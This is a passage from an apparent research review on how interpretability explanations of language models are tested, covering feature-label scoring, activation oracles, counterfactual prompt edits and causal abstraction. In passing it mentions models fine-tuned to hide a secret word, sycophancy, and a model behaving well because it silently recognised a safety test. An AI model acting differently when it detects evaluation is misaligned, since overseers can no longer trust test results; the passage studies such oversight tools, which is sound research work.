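where corr is the correlation across the tokens of one excerpt. If five tokens have true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. Predictions half as large would score the same, because correlation ignores scale.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test called *detection* that takes less compute. The scoring model is given the label and a whole excerpt, and predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Because each answer is short, researchers can include excerpts with a wider range of activation strengths. They also include excerpts on which the feature is inactive, so a label can lose points for being too broad as well as too narrow. Detection is less strict than *fuzzing*,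 the marked-token test that Heap and colleagues used on random networks, because it doesn't check which token activates the feature.

The choice of test excerpts can matter more than the quality of the label. As an illustration, take an invented feature that is active on 1,000 excerpts in a corpus of 100,000. It responds to any kind of judging, including talent shows and wine competitions, but most strongly to court rulings. A labelling model that sees only the strongest excerpts calls it "court rulings". This label fits 200 of the active excerpts, including the 100 strongest, and also 100 excerpts on which the feature is inactive. If the scoring model applies the label without mistakes, the results are:

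| Test excerpts | Correct on active excerpts | Correct on inactive excerpts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest and 100 random inactive ones | 100% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 100 from the whole range of activation and 100 random inactive ones | 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| The 100 strongest and the 100 inactive ones about court rulings | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random excerpts from the corpus | 20% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

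The first test misses both faults of the label because it includes none of the weakly activating excerpts that the label fails to cover, and random text mentions court rulings too rarely to produce more than a few false positives. The label's score on the last test looks just as good, but a label that fitted no excerpts would get 99.0%. To find both faults, researchers need active excerpts of every activation strength and inactive excerpts that fit the label.

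*Semantic Regexes* (2025) addresses the first requirement by drawing its active excerpts evenly from ten levels of activation. Its version of fuzzing also marks tokens in random excerpts in the same pattern as in active ones, so that the number of marked tokens doesn't reveal which excerpts are active. But the excerpts can still all come from one corpus.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) first showed why a label needs to be tested on a second corpus, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded the final-layer activation that represents each sentence as a whole. They then read the ten sentences in each corpus that most activated a given neuron.

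Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about what a song meant. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who labelled the neuron using Quora questions and tested the label on more of them would probably have confirmed that it was about songs.

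Annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 random sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The result for random directions is a warning, because they looked as meaningful as neurons even though there was no reason to expect them to mean anything. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

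Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, and which neighbours these are depends on the corpus.

Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would happen for about 1.7% in a single corpus and hardly ever in all four. Someone who checked only one corpus would therefore accept at least ten times as many relations as someone who checked all four.

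Mixing the corpora is a weaker remedy than testing on each separately. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion, partly because the top prompts for each came from at least two parts of the Pile. But a mixture can still hide a second meaning, as the BERT results show. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten of the combined corpus would all have come from one source, so the pattern in the other would not have appeared.

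### Reading an activation or guessing the text

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the copy's second layer, they add an activation v from the studied model to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

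h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set for these oracles had about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), some were yes/no classifications, and in the rest the oracle had to give the words just before or after the place the activation came from.

A correct answer may show very little. If the input mentions the United States and the question asks for the country's currency, the oracle only has to recover the words "United States" from the activation, because it can already match the country to the dollar. This shortcut is called *text inversion*. Testing on new countries doesn't reveal it, because the oracle can match those to their currencies too.

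Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how well the shortcut works. On six kinds of fact, a Llama model that they had trained to describe activations was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary Llama that saw the input text but no activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Given these imperfect reconstructions, the ordinary Llama again averaged 64%. The benchmark therefore couldn't show that the describing model had read anything from the activations except the input.

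To rule out the shortcut, they taught the studied model facts that the describing model didn't know. They invented people, wrote biographies of them and fine-tuned only the studied model on these texts. The input then gave just a person's name. In the first version of the data, a person's tastes and country fitted the origin of the name. The second version shuffled these attributes between people, and the third used made-up names and made-up attributes. The describing model's accuracy was:

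| Version | Country | Sport | Music | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three versions are entity splits because they test the describing model on new people, but only the second and third stop it from guessing the country from the name.

The describing model may have scored zero because the facts are hard to find in the activations, so the zeros don't prove that it ignores activations. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the studied model's activations scored only 18% to 38% on new people, where guessing would score at least 10%. The reverse experiment, in which only the describing model had learned about the invented people, is more informative. The describing model still gave the "right" answer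 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been guesses, but none can have come from knowledge in the studied model.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. They also tested an oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so this is good evidence that it can read more from activations than the input text.

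Such questions are harder to write about an ordinary model, because the oracle shares its knowledge. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cut a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions raised the oracles' score on a set of benchmarks from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The language model may still write questions that the text answers, so a text-only baseline is still necessary. On one task, explaining why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle beat such a baseline when it received the last 50 activations, but scored much lower with only the last one.

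The scoring method can also make an oracle look worse than it is. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, which is chance, but its AUC was 0.83. It tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct.

### New features and new kinds of vector

Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to write the label of an SAE feature directly from its direction. They used features of Llama-3.1-8B with existing labels and held out 50 per layer. A large dictionary often contains several similar features, so a model could do well on held-out ones by repeating the label of a similar training feature. As a control, the researchers gave each held-out feature the label of the closest training feature.

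They scored labels for held-out features by their similarity to the existing label, as judged by a language model. For complete activations and for differences between two activations, which have no existing labels, they used the simulator. All scores are out of 100:

| Source of the label | Held-out features | Complete activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
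| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Closest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On held-out features, a control that copies a label gets more than three quarters of the trained Llama's score, so this split is a mild test. Both trained models beat the control here. On complete activations, Llama still beats the control, but Qwen scores far below it. A researcher who tested only on held-out features would have seen a six-point gap between the two models and missed Qwen's failure on complete activations.

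The existing labels are also unreliable, so a new label can be better than the one it fails to match. When the researchers examined 100 of the trained Llama's labels that had scored zero, they attributed about 44% of the cases to a poor original label and about 27% to an unexplained error by the trained model.

In a second task, the models predicted the results of interchange interventions on Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact result 64.0% of the time, and a trained Llama 54.1%. Li, Guo and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But when they trained the copy of Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, it scored 59.9%, only about four points lower and still above Llama. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from better predicting how Qwen responds to a text, rather than from better interpreting the activation.

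### Predicting what an edit will change

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that tests this on behaviour that arises in ordinary use. CHIVE samples a model's responses to real user prompts, and an AI agent picks out an unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

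In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function called with the values 10 and 2. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

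CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent picked those edits as worth trying. The language model that describes each edit isn't given its effect, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

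Another AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also query a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled features, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which is a model trained to describe any activation in free text. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUCs were:

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
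|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more queries or tried to improve the agent's instructions.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the conversation. It needed to know whether one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated this link in 3 of 479 cases. The descriptions were sometimes misleading. Gemma once filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel because it was the default value of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers,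 and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

These tools had done well on models fine-tuned to hold a secret. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. Success on fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will explain ordinary behaviour.

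The test favours agents that read only the conversation, because every cause in it can be edited in the prompt. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author says that the tools seem most promising where such edits are difficult, such as when a model behaves well because it has recognised a safety test without saying so. This is a fair limit on the result, but it also means that nobody has a simple way to check the tools where they would be most useful. In a post about the work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards (its safety reports on new models) don't compare the tools with a reader who has only the transcript.

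### Training models on the results of edits

The same researchers used CHIVE's results to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They tested the models on new conversations from the same source and on simulated conversations from PETRI, a tool that tests models for misconduct. PETRI is the cleaner test because some requests in the first source share a template. The researchers kept at most five prompts with the same opening and removed exact overlaps with the training data, but a few near-copies could remain. On both sources, the trained models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations.

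A further test used planted hints, which the training data hadn't targeted. Either a user gave an opinion on who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, or a quiz question came with a suggested answer. The model had to say whether its response would change without the hint. Half of the cases had the answer "Yes", so the published error rates imply these accuracies:

| Model | Test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
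|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | opinions | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | quiz hints | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | opinions | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | quiz hints | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, though only slightly for the larger model on opinions. That model still answered "No" too often, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked the examples.

This is real generalisation to new kinds of prompt, but it needn't involve introspection. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li, Guo and colleagues had earlier found that models from the same two families predicted themselves better, in a narrower test with hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile,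 or that a model has to learn the target's general behaviour before any inside knowledge improves its predictions.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On hints, the larger model named the true cause more often after training (68%, up from 59%), but the smaller one didn't improve. On new conversations, the researchers gave the explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse because the explanations' specific, confident claims about what an edit would do were often false.

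## When an explanation fails on new data, is it wrong or has the model switched mechanism?

A low score on new data can result from a flaw in the explaining map or from a change in the network's mechanism. Suppose the map identifies a subspace for the order of two names, and this explanation works on active sentences but fails on passive ones. The map may never have captured how the network orders names, or the network may handle passive sentences differently. In the second case, the explanation could still be right about active sentences.

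### Four causes and their tests

A failed transfer has four main possible causes:

1. *The map memorised its training data.* It did not describe the mechanism even on familiar inputs.
2. *The network uses another mechanism on the new inputs.* The explanation may be right about the old ones.
3. *The network runs the same algorithm in another place or direction.* The explanation is right about the algorithm, but the map looks for it in the wrong part of the activations.
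4. *The network no longer does the task.* An account of how it gets the right answer then has nothing to describe.

The easiest test is to measure the network's own accuracy on the new data. If it answers a two-way question correctly only 55% of the time, a low IIA is no surprise. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the network answers correctly, but this can hide a fault in the explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) compared several IOI circuits with GPT-2 small. The circuits gave the same answer as the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Zhang traced some of the network's errors to computations that the circuit had left out. An explanation meant to cover all of the network's behaviour therefore also needs to be tested on the prompts the network gets wrong.

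If the network still does the task on the new data, the next step is to train the same kind of map on part of that data and test it on the rest. A good score shows that such a map can be used to find something useful there. The refitted map also needs a hard train-test split, because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps fitted even an untrained network, but no longer did when tested on new names.

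The researcher can then compare the two maps. For two subspaces of k dimensions, with perpendicular unit directions as the rows of W₁ and W₂, one measure is

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of W₁W₂ᵀ) / k

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space overlap by about 128/4,096, or 3%. Low overlap is weak evidence of a difference, because both subspaces can include directions that later layers ignore. Training two maps on the *same* data from different random starts shows how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

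Testing each map on both sets of data is more informative. These scores are invented for illustration, for a network that is 98% accurate on both kinds of sentence and a test where guessing gives 50%:

| Map | IIA on active sentences | IIA on passive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on active sentences | 95% | 55% |
| Fitted on passive sentences | 56% | 94% |

The top row shows the failure to explain, and the bottom row narrows down the cause. Here each map works only on its own kind of sentence. The network could be using two mechanisms or one mechanism in two places, or both maps could have memorised a sentence pattern. Testing each map on new names and new templates for its own kind of sentence would check for memorisation.

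Other bottom rows would point elsewhere:

| Passive map on active / passive sentences | Network's accuracy on passive sentences | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 94% / 95% | high | One map works for both, so the active map was at fault |
| 56% / 94% | high | Another mechanism, another place, or two memorising maps |
| 52% / 54% | high | The network doesn't use the proposed variable on passive sentences, or the search for a map failed |
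| 52% / 54% | near chance | The network no longer does the task |

The first pattern could also occur because the map contains parts of two mechanisms. This happened when Rai and colleagues selected a circuit on a mixture of two tasks, and the circuit worked on both tasks. It could also happen with a map fitted on new data, if that data happens to require both mechanisms. Making the map smaller until it fails on one kind of sentence would help to show whether it contains one mechanism or two.

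### When the explanation is at fault

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied networks that succeeded on much of the new data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the brackets they matched. The networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On deeper nesting they were right about 75% of the time.

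The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head does this by comparing a vector at the current position (a query) with a vector at each earlier position (a key). One simplification kept only the few directions that account for most of the variation in these vectors over 1,000 training strings. Another grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Interpretability researchers often use both methods to make a network's activations readable.

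With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but plots by Friedman and colleagues show that it diverged considerably on new ones. The original network still solved almost all of the new patterns, and these strings were no deeper than the training strings, so neither a failure of the network nor an unfamiliar depth can explain the gap. The simplified head tended to attend to a position that was wrong by an even number of places. It had kept the difference between odd and even depths, which is prominent in the vectors, but lost some of the finer information about depth, so it didn't match what the network computed even though it was adequate for familiar patterns.

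The cause of failure is less clear on deeper nesting. An eight-dimensional simplification failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the network may encode greater depths partly in additional directions, which the simplification dropped because it was derived only from shallower strings. If so, the network was running the same algorithm but using partly different directions.

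A simplification that isn't fitted to data can fail too. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention, which is spread over several positions, with attention to the single highest-scoring one. The simplified model matched the original on every split except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network generalises.

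They found similar gaps in code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified each network by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting. In a separate test, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when the instructions were longer. Whether a simplification fails therefore depends on the kind of shift,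 and a single unfamiliar test set could easily have missed the problem.

Fitting the simplification on the new data too might close some of these gaps. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help with clusters for greater depths, but note that a feature can matter to the network while accounting for little of the variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two main directions of variation preserved the easy feature perfectly but left the hard one at chance. The hard feature recovered only when at least four directions were kept. More varied data wouldn't fix a method that discards the hard feature because it varies too little.

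### When the network changes

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes a network whose way of solving a task depends on prompt length. The network reads a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers a question about one of the pairs. Earlier work on lists of two or three pairs had found that networks identify the position of the relevant pair and then retrieve the answer from there. The evidence for this mechanism was weaker on longer lists.

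To find out what else the network might use, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed swaps for which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. In one example, the base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The intervention copies the activation at the last token from source to base:

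| What the activation carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms became important. Many of the remaining answers came from places near the predicted position, as if the network had located the pair only roughly.

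The researchers then combined all three mechanisms in one formula, with weights that depend on where each mechanism points, and compared the formula's predicted probabilities with those of Gemma-2 2B after the swap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability. The same general pattern appeared in nine models from three families.

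This is good evidence of a change of mechanism because the researchers identified what replaced position. A low score for the positional account on long lists could, by itself, also have meant that the map had memorised short lists. But "switched" is slightly too strong, because all three mechanisms operate together and their influence changes gradually along the list.

The third cause, the same computation in another place, is easy to mistake for a change of mechanism. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) selected circuits for five tasks in three models that accept both images and text. In the counting task, the model had to count bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, which suggests two different mechanisms.

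To test this, Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit by the part of the prompt it processes (the picture or list, the question, and the final token) and swapped one part at a time between the two circuits. Swapping the parts for the question or the final token had little effect on faithfulness, even though the circuits' components overlapped by only 12% for the question and 38% for the final token, after correcting for chance. Swapping the parts for the picture or list lowered faithfulness to the level of random components. So the network processed pictures and lists differently, but the different components it used for the question and the answer were interchangeable. They call this interchangeability a form of redundancy.

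### Sorting inputs by whether swaps work

An average IIA of 70% could mean that an explanation is right on 70% of inputs, or slightly wrong on all of them. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a four-step method for finding which inputs an explanation fits.

1. *Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly.* This removes ordinary failures at the task.
2. *Find a candidate map*, for example with DAS or by swapping a whole activation.
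3. *Swap between every pair of inputs, in both directions.* Each input is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two inputs if both swaps produce the predicted output. A search then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of all possible edges are present. This group is the well-explained region, and the search can continue on the remaining inputs to find further groups.
4. *Train a classifier to predict the region of an unseen input*, from either hand-written labels or SAE features.

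The third step needs a lot of computation. For 512 prompts there are 130,816 pairs and twice as many swaps.

They first applied the method to GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C" from three comparisons of tokens. With the final answer as the variable, DAS found a site where about 78% of swaps worked. "A and B" was nearly always false in the well-explained region and nearly always true in the other. This makes sense if the site holds only C. When "A and B" is false in both prompts, the answer is C, so copying C also copies the answer. When "A and B" is true in the base prompt but false in the source, the network outputs "true" whatever C is, so the swap can fail. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, 81% of random swaps would work at a site that holds exactly C, which is close to the measured 78%.

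So DAS had identified part of the answer as the whole. Li, Tan and colleagues added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which then separated A from B. In this case the failures led to a better explanation, which also accounts for the original score.

Their second test was of the positional account of lists, in Gemma-2 2B with ten groups per prompt. Only 24% of pairs of prompts had an edge. The well-explained region was mainly questions about the first three groups and the last one, which agrees with the earlier finding about long lists. Geva's co-author Geiger worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. On unseen prompts, a rule that used only the position in the question selected a region with an IIA of 90%, where 81% of pairs had an edge. A classifier that used SAE features selected a region with an IIA of 98%, where 97% of pairs had an edge.

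The third test used the RAVEL benchmark. Multi-task DAS had learned a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. The method found one region of mainly English-speaking cities and another of mainly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. These high scores are weak evidence that the subspace encodes language. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after a swap is "English", which the network would give without any swap, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure of the subspace, which didn't work between languages. Reporting only the IIA inside each region would have hidden this failure.

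### Does a stated range save an explanation?

Rai and colleagues argue that researchers should define a circuit's scope by which examples share a computation, rather than by a task label chosen in advance. "Addition" is a human category, and a network may not handle every sum in the same way. On this view, an account of how a network retrieves an answer from a list of three pairs is still correct if the network does something else with a list of 20, as long as the researcher limits the claim to short lists.

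I think this is right when the researcher stated the claim's range before testing it, but much less convincing when the range comes from the test results. Suppose an explanation of a yes/no behaviour is worthless but agrees with the network on half of the prompts by luck. A researcher who calls those prompts the explanation's range will report 100% agreement, so no explanation could fail under this rule.

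Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the cost of narrowing visible. They let a researcher assign each input either to a hypothesis about intermediate steps or to a trivial one, in which the network computes the answer in a single step. The trivial hypothesis is always accurate because it claims nothing about what happens inside. They define

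strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial hypothesis) / (all inputs)

and report it alongside IIA. If a researcher leaves 400 of 1,000 inputs to the trivial hypothesis, the strength is 0.6. On a logic task for GPT-2 small, the single hypotheses they describe covered about half of the inputs or less at perfect IIA, while one combination of two hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. Reporting strength prevents a researcher from passing off a small range as a complete explanation. It doesn't prevent the choice of a range by its results.

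Requiring every pair in a region to work gives some protection against mistaking a chance cluster for a real region. In a graph of 512 prompts where successful pairs are connected, if 24% of pairs were connected at random, the largest fully connected group would contain only about eight prompts. The positional rule covers four of the ten positions, or about 200 of the 512 prompts if the questions are spread evenly, and most pairs within that range work, which could not happen by chance. But the English-speaking cities also form a large connected region, so a large region can show that the failures have a pattern without showing that the explanation is true inside it.

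A researcher who wants to fix the range in advance needs a rule for deciding whether an input belongs before running the intervention on it. Pîslar and colleagues could sort every possible input, because their logic task has only 64 and their arithmetic task 1,000. For ordinary text, the rule has to cover inputs nobody has tried, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to their groups. Li, Tan and colleagues provide such a rule with their classifiers. Their position-based classifier is easy to state and check. The classifier based on SAE features is more accurate, but its range is harder to put into words, and it could depend on features that behave differently in another domain.

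A researcher can legitimately draw the rule from earlier failures, provided they then test it unchanged on fresh data. The fresh data should include inputs outside the range, where the researcher predicts that the explanation will fail or names the mechanism that takes over. Inside the range, the swaps have to change the predicted answer often enough that an intervention with no effect would score badly. The researcher should also state what share of inputs the range covers and what score would count as a failure.

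The positional account's range, "the first three groups and the last", came from lists of ten. For lists of 15, the first part could mean the first three groups or the first 30% of the list, and the two readings lead to different predictions about the fourth group. The researcher would have to choose one before running the swaps.

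## Can an explanation predict what the model does on unseen inputs?

Most of the tests so far check whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of a swap or an ablation. A harder test is to predict what the network does without intervention, on inputs outside the range where the researcher found the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that explanations are good largely because they allow such predictions. They are responding to a decades-old puzzle in the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

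### Rocks that compute

*Computation in Context* (2024) describes the *simple mapping account* of computation. On this account, a system carries out a computation if we can label the system's states so that, whenever the computation goes from A to B, a system in a state labelled A next enters a state labelled B.

A physical system easily counts as implementing a computation if we can label its states however we like. Suppose a computation alternates between A and B, and a rock warms in the sun from 20.0 to 20.1 to 20.2 degrees. If we label these temperatures A, B and A, the rock carries out the computation, and with other labels it would carry out a different one. Hilary Putnam and John Searle developed *triviality arguments* of this kind. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) summarises their conclusion as the claim that almost every physical system implements every finite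 computation. If Putnam and Searle are right, we learn nothing distinctive about a brain or a network from being told that it implements an algorithm.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam had not shown that a rock does this, because the labels on the rock cover only the states it happened to pass through. Chalmers proposed a stricter account, in which the system must have a separate part for each part of the computation's state, and these parts must affect one another as the computation requires. Shagrir argues that theories designed to avoid the problem are still compatible with a weaker version of Putnam's and Searle's result.

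Geiger and colleagues see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument. If the alignment map can take any form, every algorithm that solves the network's task passes interchange interventions, even though these test how the parts of the network affect one another. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a contrived map connects them, rather than ruling such maps out. They conclude that a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little.

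One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. It uses the equality task that Sutter and colleagues gave their small networks, which is to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares each pair and then compares the two results. Now take a circuit that works out the answer directly from all four items and separately records whether the first pair matches. It never compares the second pair by itself, but we can define a variable for that comparison by setting it to "yes" whenever the two stored values are equal:

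| First pair | Second pair | Stored: first pair matches | Stored: final answer | Derived: second pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | yes | yes |
| same | different | yes | no | no |
| different | same | no | no | yes |
| different | different | no | yes | no |

The derived variable is correct in every row, and the translation is invertible. A researcher can set the derived variable only by changing the final answer it was derived from, and doing so produces the output that the obvious algorithm predicts. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm in the permissive sense, though most people would hesitate to say that it compares the second pair.

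### The child and the arrows

Geiger and colleagues show what is missing by imagining a child who succeeds at this task when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. We might explain the success by saying that the child uses the obvious algorithm. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, this explanation predicts that the child will succeed when arrows replace the faces, because only the items have changed. If the child fails, we should conclude that the first test didn't measure the general ability, and that whatever the child used to compare faces represents sameness only within a limited domain.

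A contrived map doesn't support such a prediction. We could define a "second pair matches" variable for the direct circuit because we knew its answer for every combination of the old items, but this gives no reason to expect the right answer for arrows. An explanation extends to new inputs only if the network assigns them to the right values of the variable. Geiger and colleagues expect this only when the variable is encoded in a way "native" to how the network works. They don't define "native" precisely, and they allow that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and networks and between tasks. Testing a map on new inputs is therefore also a practical way to find out whether the encoding it relies on is native.

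The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds the related view that we are justified in saying a system represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal part in how the system generalises. By this standard, a direction in a language model that tracks "same" for faces, but plays no part in how the model handles new kinds of item, would not represent sameness. Geiger and colleagues call Shea's view sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases.

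Joshi and colleagues use causal inference to argue for a similar requirement. They distinguish three levels of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next, and even evidence at the right level can fit several explanations equally well. They compare this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two explanations can make the same predictions for every prompt and intervention tried so far but different predictions for the next one.

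Joshi and colleagues raise the same objection to the more pragmatic approach of judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the goal. They therefore want researchers to state in advance the assumptions under which a finding should generalise, so that a failure can be traced to a particular assumption. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take about half the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

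### Explaining one fixed behaviour

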